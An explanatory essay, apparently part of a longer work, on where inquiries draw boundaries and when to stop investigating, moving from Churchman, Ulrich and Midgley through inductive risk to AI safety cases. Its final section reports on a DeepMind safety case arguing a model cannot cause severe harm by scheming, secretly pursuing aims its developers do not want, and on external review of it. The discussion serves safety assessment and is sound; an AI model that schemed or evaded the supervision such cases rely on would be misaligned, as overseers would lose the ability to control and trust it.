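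The department head can explain that she starts timing at the hospital door because she controls only what happens after that point. If someone asks why her control should settle what counts as waiting, she may say that this is the job the hospital gave her. Eventually she will run out of reasons, and the same would happen at a different point if she widened her boundary to include travel.

Ulrich therefore changed the test of a rational plan. In a reply to a reader below his article *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, he says that the quality of a claim depends on how people deal with being unable to justify it completely. They should be open about what they have left unjustified and limit their claims accordingly.

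Churchman used "unfolding" to mean bringing more and more of the world into an inquiry. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, use it to mean uncovering what people have already selected. They say that all plans are selective, and that once people act on a plan, its selections will serve some parties better than others. The table paraphrases their twelve questions for finding these selections.

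| What the plan rests on | People | Their concerns | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as improvement? |
| Control | Who decides? | What do they control? | What is outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What knowledge is relevant? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | How can those people escape the planners' view of things? | How can people reconcile different views of improvement? |

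The first nine questions roughly follow the nine conditions in Churchman's 1971 book. In 1979 Churchman added three more categories, including the enemies of the systems approach, and Ulrich replaced these with questions about people who have to live with a plan they did not help to make. Ulrich also treats Churchman's "Guarantor" as something to question, asking planners what they rely on for success, such as agreement among experts, and whether they should rely on it.

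Each question has two forms, one about what is the case and one about what ought to be. The department head might say that her plan benefits the patients who come to the department, and that it ought to benefit everyone in the district who needs urgent care. By comparing the two answers, she can see that she has left out people who gave up and stayed at home. She may not be able to help them this year, but she can say that her new rota has shortened the wait for people who arrive, instead of saying that it has improved emergency care in the district.

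The questions can also help ordinary people argue with experts. A man who lives under a planned flight path can't build his own model of regional transport, but he can ask who spoke for the people living there. If nobody did, the planner can't defend the omission as a technical finding. Midgley describes this use as a way to embarrass planners in public debate by exposing the limits of their expertise.

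Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three rural planning projects in Botswana, looking for interests the projects had neglected even though the planners had set out to involve local people. He and Ulrich later worked in Guyana with Makushi people, who were affected by land-use projects in which they had no direct part. A student who had tried the questions in interviews told Ulrich that people liked the idea but found the wording inaccessible. Ulrich replied that the questions were exactly as long as they needed to be, but that most people could manage with a shorter version.

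Ulrich says that choosing a boundary for practical action is a matter of legitimacy, which he leaves to democratic decision-making. He doesn't claim that his questions will lead anyone to the right boundary. As Midgley explains his position, a boundary judgment is truly rational only if everyone involved or affected has agreed to it in discussion. This brings back the endlessness that Ulrich was trying to escape, because people first have to decide who is affected, and those not yet born can't take part. He took this idea of rational discussion from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom he had criticised for the same problem. Ulrich's practical answer is to ask who will speak for people who can't speak for themselves.

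Being open about an omission doesn't repair it. If a health board announces that it has left travel time out of its inquiry, a woman who has to take the bus still loses an hour. The announcement gives her something definite to object to, but whether the board has to listen depends on how much power she has.

### Midgley: comparing several boundaries

Midgley agrees that nobody can see everything, and recommends exploring different possible boundaries. He argues that people who do this can "paradoxically achieve greater comprehensiveness" than if they took any single boundary for granted.

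In an invented example, a regional health board could compare three proposals by looking at patients' waits at the hospital, their waits from the first symptom, and the effect on family doctors.

| Proposal | Wait from arrival | Wait from first symptom | Family doctors' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away minor cases at the door | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Open an evening clinic run by family doctors | Better | Better | Worse |
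| Hire a second triage nurse | Better | Better | No change |

If the board considered only the wait from arrival, all three proposals would look like improvements. Turning people away looks good only within this narrowest boundary, while hiring the nurse helps patients without burdening the doctors. The evening clinic would shorten patients' waits by taking up doctors' evenings, so the board has to decide whether that is fair.

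Even if the board has drawn one wider boundary around all three columns, keeping them apart lets it see who gains and who loses. To combine them into a single score, the board would have had to decide how many minutes of waiting equal an hour of a doctor's evening, and the total would have hidden the disagreement.

Even so, "comprehensiveness" overstates what this achieves. The board learns how much its conclusion depends on where it sets the boundary, but it may still miss something outside all three boundaries. For example, if none of the columns includes the cost to taxpayers, the nurse will appear to cost nothing.

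Midgley also asks why some people and issues are repeatedly left outside the boundary. When one group draws a narrow boundary and another draws a wider one, the people or issues in between become "marginal". Each group may then treat them as "sacred" (valued) or "profane" (devalued), and institutions can make one of these attitudes permanent. For example, hospital staff who call patients with minor complaints time-wasters will find it easier to leave those patients' waiting times out of the figures.

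This makes Midgley suspicious of agreement. Everyone involved may accept a boundary because they all ignore the same thing. His example is the habit of planning for industry and the economy while neglecting the non-human environment. The measuring rod that expands with the object presents the same problem. In such cases, he thinks the planner may need to bring in outsiders to challenge the consensus.

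People brought in from outside don't always make agreement harder. Midgley once helped plan reforms to the British mental health and criminal justice systems with people who had recently been detained against their will. He expected them to resist the whole idea of forced detention, but none did. They wanted to discuss when it was justified.

### How much of the criticism remains?

Ulrich and Midgley both keep Churchman's beliefs that drawing a boundary is an ethical choice and that planners need others to challenge them. Ulrich drops the hope of getting ever closer to the whole. Midgley keeps a modest form of that hope, but drops the principle, shared by Churchman and Ulrich, that moral judgments should apply equally to everyone. He points out that British immigration rules were presented as protecting a universal right to live with the person one loves, but allowed only one spouse, who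 had to be of the opposite sex. This example could equally support the principle, since a gay couple could complain that officials had failed to apply the right to everyone.

Both revisions deal well with the circle between models and information. Planners can start without a model of the whole if they admit that their starting point is an assumption and compare what follows from a different one. The revisions also reduce the danger of overreach, because neither Ulrich nor Midgley lets an expert settle the boundary alone. Hoos's officials could have put the twelve questions to the aerospace companies before signing a contract. But she also described consulting firms that specialised in writing impressive proposals, and such firms would soon learn to write impressive answers to the questions as well.

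Ulrich has the better answer to the charge of emptiness. A planner can agree to consider everything relevant and carry on as before. But if he has to say who speaks for the people under the flight path, he must either name somebody or admit that nobody does, and others can then check his answer.

The objection about time and effort remains the strongest. Ulrich lets people stop early if they are honest about it, but the public discussion he wants can take a long time. Comparing boundaries also takes work, because each may need its own evidence. The street children's project used individual interviews, a focus group, and separate workshops for young people and professionals. A health board with three weeks might have time to compare two boundaries, but neither Ulrich nor Midgley gives it a rule for deciding which two, or whether a third would be worth the delay.

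## When is it right to stop inquiring?

When a health board stops studying a question and sets its budget, other people have to live with the result. The board may have stopped too soon and missed a danger that another week's work would have revealed, or it may have kept studying too long while patients waited. The decision to stop can therefore be right or wrong, just as a decision to close a ward can. Early in his career, Churchman treated this as a statistical question about how much evidence people need before they accept a claim.

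### How much evidence is enough?

*Statistics, Pragmatics, Induction* (Churchman, 1948) starts from the traditional view that scientists observe particular facts and then infer a general statement that accounts for them. More than one general statement will fit the same facts, so philosophers had looked for other signs of a good inference, such as simplicity. Churchman looked to purpose, holding in this paper and in his book *Theory of Experimental Inference*, also published in 1948, that how much evidence is enough depends on what people will use the claim for.

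Suppose ammunition testers fire a sample of cartridges and they all work. If the army wants the batch for target practice, a few duds will waste an afternoon, but in combat they could get soldiers killed. The evidence is the same either way, yet the testers should ask for more of it before they pass the batch for combat.

Many philosophers wanted to keep such considerations out of science. The philosopher Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that they separated how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and held that only reason and evidence should count in justifying it.

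In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that values come into the justification of hypotheses too. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence completely proves one. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, Rudner thought people should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the question that way.

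None of this lets a scientist accept a claim because she would like it to be true. Her values affect how much evidence she asks for, but the evidence still has to support the claim.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term they took from Carl Hempel. *認識論と倫理学の交差点としての「帰納のリスク」* (Shimizu, 2021), a Japanese survey of the debate, calculates this risk for the belt buckles. The factory makes them in lots of 1,000, of which 1 per cent are normally faulty. An inspector takes 20 from each lot and hopes to catch any lot in which 10 per cent are faulty. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a larger sample.

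| Buckles inspected | Passes the lot if she finds | Good lots rejected | Bad lots passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | At most 2 faulty | 0.1% | 67.7% |
| 20 | At most 1 faulty | 1.7% | 39.2% |
| 20 | None faulty | 18.2% | 12.2% |
| 40 | At most 1 faulty | 6.1% | 8.0% |

If an inspector checks only 20 buckles from a lot, she can catch more bad lots only by rejecting more good ones. Customers lose when she passes a bad lot, and the manufacturer loses when she rejects a good one, so whoever chooses the rule also decides who is more likely to lose. If she checks 40 buckles, she can catch more bad lots and reject fewer good ones than under the strictest rule for 20, but the work takes twice as long. She has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time.

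### Could scientists just report the odds?

Rudner expected the objection that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 per cent has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the reply anyway. He agreed that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe, or unsafe, will fail one of them. If she instead tells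 both the doctor and the vet how probable it is that the vaccine is safe, each can decide according to what is at stake.

Jeffrey admitted that his view faced difficulties that might be fatal. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest, though he replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either.

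Jeffrey was right that one verdict can't serve every use. But even a scientist who only reports probabilities has to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Jeffrey wanted her to assign a probability on the evidence currently available, and how much is available depends partly on how long she looked. If she stops after testing ten vials, she may report an honest probability, but the doctor can still complain that she should have tested a hundred.

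Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, revived the argument and extended it to earlier stages of research. Scientists can make mistakes when they choose a method, record the data or interpret them, and any of these mistakes can have consequences outside science. In one of her examples, which concerns the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. If a pathologist calls every doubtful case benign, the chemical will look safer. A regulator who sees only the final probability can't tell how the pathologist classified these cases, so he can't allow for it.

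In Douglas's examples, values have an indirect role, because they matter only through the consequences of a possible error. She distinguishes this from the direct role they play when researchers reject an experiment because it would mistreat people. She argues that if scientists need not consider the predictable consequences of their mistakes, they are not morally responsible for what they do as scientists. She doesn't try to prove in this paper that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, but the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who would exempt them.

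The debate is livelier now than when it began. Shimizu found 42 citations of Rudner's paper from the 1990s and 336 from the 2010s. Philosophers increasingly support Rudner's conclusion, though they disagree about what counts as inductive risk, and some still reject his argument outright. Outside philosophy, the dominant view is still Jeffrey's, that neutral advisers should inform the politicians who decide.

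Another of Rudner's critics, Isaac Levi, granted that scientists accept hypotheses but thought they could do so without considering practical consequences. A scientist who wants only the truth can value all correct answers equally and all wrong answers equally, however people might use them. This works well enough for the distance to a star, but less well for the safety of a vaccine when doctors are waiting to use the answer. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele 2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists in this position, who have to put their findings in a form that policy makers can use.

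Some of Rudner's defenders also distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means relying on it in one's plans. People can't usually choose what they believe, but they can choose what they accept. A health board may believe that a drug is safe and still refuse to treat the matter as settled, because a mistake would be serious. On this view, a board that stops inquiring must be justified in relying on what it has found, but it doesn't have to be certain.

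### What would another answer be worth?

Jeffrey also considered whether it is worth inquiring at all. In one of Plato's dialogues, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. Socrates replies, in part, that people will be braver and less helpless if they believe they ought to inquire. Jeffrey read this as a bet. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, it is worth looking even when the chance of success is one in a thousand.

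That is a good reason to start, but it would also justify going on almost indefinitely. To decide when to stop, people need to compare how much the next piece of work is likely to improve the decision with the resources it would use. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the value of information, and their rule is to inquire further only if it is greater than the value of those resources.

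Suppose a water company could save $10 million by switching to a cheaper treatment chemical. There is a 5 per cent chance that the new chemical would make old pipes release lead into the drinking water. If it did, switching would result in a net loss of $90 million, including a dollar value for the harm to people's health. If the company keeps the old chemical, it gains and loses nothing.

If the company switches at once, it can expect to gain (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 90) = $5 million. If it first had a perfectly reliable answer about the lead, it would switch only if the chemical was safe, and could expect to gain 0.95 × 10 = $9.5 million. The answer is therefore worth up to $4.5 million, so a study that provides it for $2 million is worth buying.

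Suppose $80 million of the possible loss would fall on families in old houses, and the company counts only the $10 million it would have to pay.

| What the company counts if the water is contaminated | Switch at once ($ million) | Switch after a perfect answer ($ million) | Most the answer is worth ($ million) | Pay 2 for the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss of 90 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
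| Only its own loss of 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | No |

The company has followed the rule correctly in both rows. It rejects the study in the second row because it had already decided not to count the families' losses. So the rule can't settle where an inquiry should draw its boundary, because people have to draw one before they can use the rule. The rule also makes the omission harder to discover, because the company would have learned about the lead from the study it rejects.

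The rule is still useful when people disagree about the boundary. The study is worth its price if the company counts at least $40 million of the loss, because 0.05 × 40 = 2. Managers who argue about whether the families would lose $50 million or $80 million can therefore agree to pay for the study. A manager who opposes the study has to defend counting less than $30 million of the families' losses.

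Real studies can also miss problems. If this one never gave a false alarm but caught the problem only half the time, it would be worth half of $4.5 million, or $2.25 million, and the company should still buy it. If it caught the problem only a third of the time, it would be worth $1.5 million, which is less than it costs.

But someone also has to estimate the 5 per cent. The company could pay for research to improve that estimate, but it would then have to estimate whether the research was worthwhile. If it applies the rule at every stage, it will never finish, so at some point it has to rely on a judgment it hasn't calculated (one of Ulrich's justification break-offs). Nor can it put a value on answering a question that nobody has thought to ask. If no one at the company has suspected lead, it won't consider paying for the study.

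### The growl of a wicked problem

Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that planners can't tell from a social policy problem itself when to stop working on it. They called such problems "wicked" because people can't describe them definitively or agree on an objective measure of fairness. Someone solving an equation can tell when she has finished, but a planner dealing with crime can always trace its causes further and try for a better plan. He stops because he runs out of time, money or patience, or because he thinks the plan is good enough.

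This describes planning well, but some reasons for stopping are still better than others. A planner who finds that another study would cost more than it could save has a better reason than one who is bored. In both cases the reason comes from outside the problem, since it depends on what else people could do with the money and who would have to wait.

Churchman had heard Rittel use the term "wicked problem" at a seminar some years earlier. In his editorial *Wicked Problems*, Churchman (1967) warned his own profession that taming part of a wicked problem is morally wrong. He described two ways of taming such a problem. People can create a good feeling or a consensus about it, or, as operations researchers do, carve off a piece that they can solve and leave the rest to a manager. Churchman thought this tamed only the growl, so that "the wicked problem no longer shows its teeth before it bites".

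Churchman thought an analyst had a weak defence if he said honestly that he had dealt with only part of the problem. He wrote that after months of expensive work on a large computer program, the manager is bound to get the impression that most of the problem has been solved, whatever the analyst tells him. He asked whether "informing" the manager means protecting oneself legally or trying to reach a deep mutual understanding of what remains unsolved.

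An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, partly supports his suspicion. People guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosing a conflict of interest is only loosely similar to telling someone that a model is incomplete, but the experiment does show that people can hear an honest warning and still rely too much on the advice.

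Partial work can also do harm even when nobody has said anything misleading. Suppose the water company has switched chemicals, and the new one is dissolving both rust and lead. Families complain because the water is brown. The company fits a filter that removes the rust, and its engineers report that the filter does not remove lead. The water is now clear, so the complaints stop, and families who had been buying bottled water go back to the tap. They were judging the water by its colour and never read the report.

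If the company instead replaces the lead pipes in schools this year and in houses later, it has also solved only part of the problem. But the children are safer at school, and as long as the families know that their own pipes are still dangerous, the company isn't hiding anything from them.

Churchman's principle is too broad, but the usual excuse for partial work is too lenient. Partial work is wrong if the people who rely on it will predictably mistake it for complete work, or if it removes warning signs they would otherwise have had and doesn't replace them. Both conditions depend on what people will come to believe and do, so an accurate caveat deep in a report isn't enough by itself. Rittel and Webber make a similar point when they object to planners treating a wicked problem as tame or taming it too early.

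### What do people owe when they stop?

People who stop an inquiry have several duties, because the boundary they rely on may be wrong and others may suffer if it is.

Inquirers should say what they left out and why. Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they were precise about the value judgments they had made and those they might have made instead. A list of omissions isn't enough. A water company, for example, might leave old pipes out of a study because it found that they made no difference, or because it never looked. A resident who reads only "old pipes were outside the scope of the study" can't tell which, so she doesn't know whether to worry. The company also has to tell the people at risk, in words they will understand, and check that they have understood.

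Admitting that it ignored the families is not the company's only duty, because they are in the same danger whether or not it does so. People may think this duty is the only one because it is easy to perform.

People who stop inquiring should also give more weight to irreversible harm. If the company could detect the lead within days and switch back before anyone fell ill, the loss might be $15 million instead of $90 million. Switching at once would then be worth (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 15) = $8.75 million, and a perfect answer would be worth only $0.75 million. Switching without the study and watching the water closely would be sensible. But switching back would not repair the permanent damage that lead can do to a child's development.

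Giving the higher figure more weight would count the permanent damage twice if the calculation were complete, because the figure already includes that damage. But the company knows that it may have left something out, and if it can reverse a decision, it can also correct mistakes that no one listed. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more have a reason to avoid an irreversible step, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. Rittel and Webber made a similar point about freeways: planners can't build one to see how it works and then easily correct it.

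It is hard to say how much more weight irreversible harm deserves. Statisticians have proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought this was far too cautious as a general rule. He believed people should follow it under some conditions, but said nobody had worked out what those were. Severe and permanent harm to people who can't avoid it seems a good candidate for one such condition. Even then, the company couldn't follow the rule literally, because it would have to reject the new chemical even if the chance of contamination were one in a billion.

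The people who stop inquiring should also consider who will be harmed if they are wrong. Jeffrey's paper describes a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If he values an afternoon's skating as much as he dislikes getting wet, and thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, it is rational for him to try it. He will get the skating or the soaking himself, so nobody else has much right to demand that he measure the ice first. The water company would also be acting on good odds, nineteen to one, but it would keep the savings while the families drank the water. The families can reasonably ask for more evidence than the company would need if it were risking only its own money.

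The company should include the families' losses in its calculation and ask them what they would lose before it decides that it has heard enough. This doesn't give every family a veto, because almost any change to a city's water will put somebody at risk, and so will refusing to change it. The company should be especially careful when the people who would suffer from a mistake are the ones it didn't consult, because they are the most likely to have noticed what it missed.

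Finally, people who stop an inquiry should say what would make them start again. Even the Bureau of Standards, which had the last word about the bag of sugar, can change its methods. Churchman mentions that the standard of length was changed from a platinum bar to a wavelength of light for the sake of cost, simplicity and finer measurement. The water company might decide in advance to test fifty old houses every month and switch back if more than two have too much lead. Somebody has to be responsible for the tests and have the power to act on the results.

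The company should choose the number before it switches, because once it has spent money on the new chemical, its managers will find it easier to explain away a third bad house. A fixed number covers only the trouble they expected, so residents also need a way to reopen the question when they find something else. They should have to bring some evidence or show that the company overlooked a group of people. It is always true that the company might be wrong, so if saying so were enough, its opponents could keep the question open forever.

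### Waiting also does harm

All these duties take time, and while people perform them, others may suffer or die. Shimizu points out that patients may die if testers wrongly reject a medicine that could have saved them, and that this error is more serious if the patients have no other treatment.

The water company's first calculation did not count any harm from waiting. Suppose that part of the $10 million gain comes from fewer stomach infections, and that each month of delay reduces the gain by $1 million. After a two-month study costing $2 million, the company can expect (0.95 × 8) − 2 = $5.6 million, which is more than the $5 million from switching at once. After a three-month study at the same cost, it can expect only (0.95 × 7) − 2 = $4.65 million, so it should switch at once. These figures give no extra weight to irreversible harm. Such weight could justify the longer study if the infections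 are mild, but not if they kill people.

Doctors faced this problem in 1986, in a trial that compared the drug AZT with a placebo in people with AIDS or a severe related illness. When 19 patients on the placebo had died and only one on AZT, the trial's monitoring board ended it early so that the remaining placebo patients could have the drug. If the board had waited, it would have learned more about how long the benefit lasted, but more patients on the placebo would probably have died.

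The board's decision did not settle whether the many people who had the virus but no symptoms should take AZT straight away. A later trial, Concorde, found that starting the drug at once did not help them live longer than waiting until they became ill. The doctors in the first trial had enough evidence to treat their own patients but not people without symptoms, much as Jeffrey's vet might be ready to use the vaccine before the doctor was.

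The harm done by waiting is therefore a reason to weigh delay when deciding how long to inquire, and sometimes to stop early. It doesn't excuse anyone from the duties, most of which take much less time than the inquiry. The AZT board could end the trial without claiming to know what the drug would do for healthier people. The company could switch at once in districts where all the pipes are new, and test the chemical before using it in the others.

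People who continue an inquiry should also have to justify doing so. Officials sometimes commission a study because they would rather not decide, as Hoos saw in California, and the people who suffer from the delay may never find out that it harmed them. A family may sue over a death caused by a bad drug, but usually nobody counts the patients who die before a good drug reaches the market. A board that asks for another six months should therefore say who will be waiting, what it expects to learn, and which answer would change its decision, and it should stop inquiring if no answer would.

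## Why does an AI safety case need a closed scope?

The water company in the last section could have switched chemicals at once in districts where all the pipes were new. Before allowing this, a regulator might ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the new chemical is safe enough to use there. Its writer has to decide where to stop inquiring and write that decision down, because someone else will judge it. Some AI companies now write safety cases too, and outside reviewers who studied one such case could not tell how much it covered.

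### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the water company writes a case for a new district called Northside.

| Part | What it contains | The company's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the company wants readers to accept | The new chemical will not push lead above the legal limit in Northside in the next year |
| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | Lead in tap water comes from old pipes and fittings, and Northside has none |
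| Evidence | Records, measurements and test results | Building records and samples from 200 taps |
| Context | The setting and use that the claim is about | Northside only, at the planned dose |
| Assumptions | What the company relies on without proving it | The supplier delivers the chemical at the stated strength |

The argument is easy to leave out, because a large set of test results can look convincing without one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise an AI safety case template for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports the claim.

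A safety case, on a standard definition, shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A company's case for one setting therefore does not cover another. The scope of a case is the system, uses, setting, harms and period that it explicitly covers. The scope is closed if a reader can tell whether the claim covers any particular use, place, harm or date. A closed scope can be wide, and the company can change it later if it states the change and checks the argument again.

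### From reactors and oil platforms to AI

Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. They became better known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*, report that the first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for each installation. Under the rules that followed, the regulator had to accept the case before operations could begin. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, writes that operators had finished implementing these rules by November 1995.

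Britain's railways had to produce safety cases from 1994, and its armed forces adopted them in 2002. Strict licensing had tended to move responsibility from the operator to the regulator. A safety case leaves it with the operator, who has to argue that the system is safe and keep that argument true.

The offshore rules also covered a unit that was convenient to assess, since a platform has one operator and visible edges. Even so, part of the hazard could lie outside those edges, as pipelines from neighbouring platforms had kept feeding the fire on Piper Alpha.

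Writing a safety case does not make a system safe. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains that a hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. Critics call it "paper safety" when a case only confirms what its authors already believed. Sujan and colleagues (2016) mention studies that found little evidence that safety cases work well as a tool for regulators. So a safety case needs a closed scope before anyone can judge it, but a case with a closed scope can still be bad.

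AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the early papers, tells developers to begin by defining three things. The "macrosystem" is the collection of AI models, other software and people that the developer wants to deploy. The "deployment setting" is what the macrosystem interacts with, such as users and online services, and the "deployment window" is how long it will operate before somebody has to reassess it. This was a good start on scope, but Feakins and colleagues object that such work concentrates on the moment of release. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they begin designing and maintain it until they scrap the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions people made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the argument.

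### What goes wrong when the scope is open

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing aims its developers do not want. It reasoned that a model could do so only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and had a basic grasp of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model fell short.

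*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case as unusually explicit. But the six outside reviewers could not work out its scope, though each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They did not know whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The case did not define "severe harm" or describe what would make the case invalid. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release the model or had written it only as research.

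An AI safety case needs a definition of severe harm before anyone can check its claim. Here, severe harm means losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. This definition makes the claim checkable, but the people who chose it also partly decided what the claim would be.

The reviewers also had trouble refuting the case. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers cited two accidents in reply. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses in Britain alone estimated at $2 billion or more. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. The CrowdStrike loss is above it, but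 DeepMind could reply that it had been writing about deliberate sabotage, not accidents. The reviewers had already noted that they could not tell whether the case covered mistakes.

A developer making a safety case claims that the risk is acceptably low in every situation in scope. A reviewer can check this claim by testing a sample of those situations or by finding a reason that applies to all of them, and can refute it by finding one where the risk is too high. If the scope is open, the developer can protect a bad case from refutation by dismissing any counterexample as out of scope. A critic can also keep naming situations that the developer has not considered, which prevents even a good case from succeeding.

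Claims with numbers in them depend on closure even more plainly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software largely by itself. The case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. It divides this allowance between harm from human malice, harm from the agent's mistakes and harm from scheming:

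1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The sum of the risks allotted to each group of harms limits the total risk only if the groups cover every kind of harm in the claim. If somebody later finds a kind that belongs to none of them, no permitted risk is left to allot to it. With an open scope, nobody can say whether the list of groups is complete.

A regulator who accepts a case with an open scope doesn't know what she has permitted. Suppose she accepts one for "the coding agent", and a month later the company lets the agent read customer records. She and the company can then disagree about whether her approval covers an agent with that access, and the case doesn't settle it.

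Responsibility also has to attach to something definite. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give the example of a construction company that can put up fences on the roof it is mending but not on the neighbour's. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends drawing the boundary around the conditions for an accident that the designers have some control over, so that they can turn each hazard into a requirement. This is close to the rule attributed to Churchman, that a factor belongs inside the system if it matters and somebody can do something about it. If the scope is open, people can't divide up the hazards, and each may assume that somebody else is dealing with the hazards outside their own control.

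### Why a general-purpose model is hard to enclose

An oil platform's operator knows before building it that it will produce oil and gas, but a general-purpose model may be used for tasks as different as drafting a letter and changing a bank's software. Developers can list the uses they intend, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. Methods for doing so are immature, and most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

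Customers also change the system by connecting the model to their own data and adding "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Clymer and colleagues warned that a developer's testers would probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task, so the model may be able to do more for a customer than it did in the tests. Risk management standards call for each organisation to say whether it is a producer, provider or customer of AI, but a customer that trains a model further on its own data is partly a producer too.

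The customer may also receive less than the developer tested. DeepMind's case covered the model's use inside Google and relied on the supervision there. Barrett and colleagues point out that RobotCorp would get the model without that supervision. They argue that DeepMind's case was therefore not really about what the model was unable to do. Even when a developer runs the whole service, safety depends on input filters, monitoring, identity checks and plans for handling incidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that these may interact in ways that people would miss by studying each one separately.

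Models also change between tests. According to DeepMind's documents, if a model stays below the company's alert thresholds, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will too. The outside reviewers doubted this because some of the abilities being tested also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve them.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) allows for this movement by defining the most advanced AI by its capabilities, without a fixed threshold for size or computing power. The report also leaves out military uses, though it calls them an important part of the subject. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they know not to rely on the report for military questions.

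Some harms are apparent only across many copies of a system. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a sound case like RobotCorp's, with a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 over three months. If accidents at different companies are independent, the chance of an accident at one or more of them is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If all the copies share a flaw, accidents may instead be rare but happen at many companies at once. No company has made a false claim, yet neither possibility appears in any of the cases. Clymer and colleagues asked developers to assess how the parts of their own system might cause harm together, which would help with copies run by one company but not with copies spread across a thousand.

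Other harms depend on how people respond to a system's output. Dobbe describes software that predicts crime from police records. If officers have patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will have recorded more arrests there. Officers follow the software's predictions back to those neighbourhoods and make more arrests, which become new training data for the software. A technician who examined only the predictions could correct some bias in them without seeing this feedback loop.

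The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers measure only how much risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be their own last model or a competitor's. If each new model is allowed to add 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, total risk doubles after about fifteen models, even though every developer has stayed within the limit.

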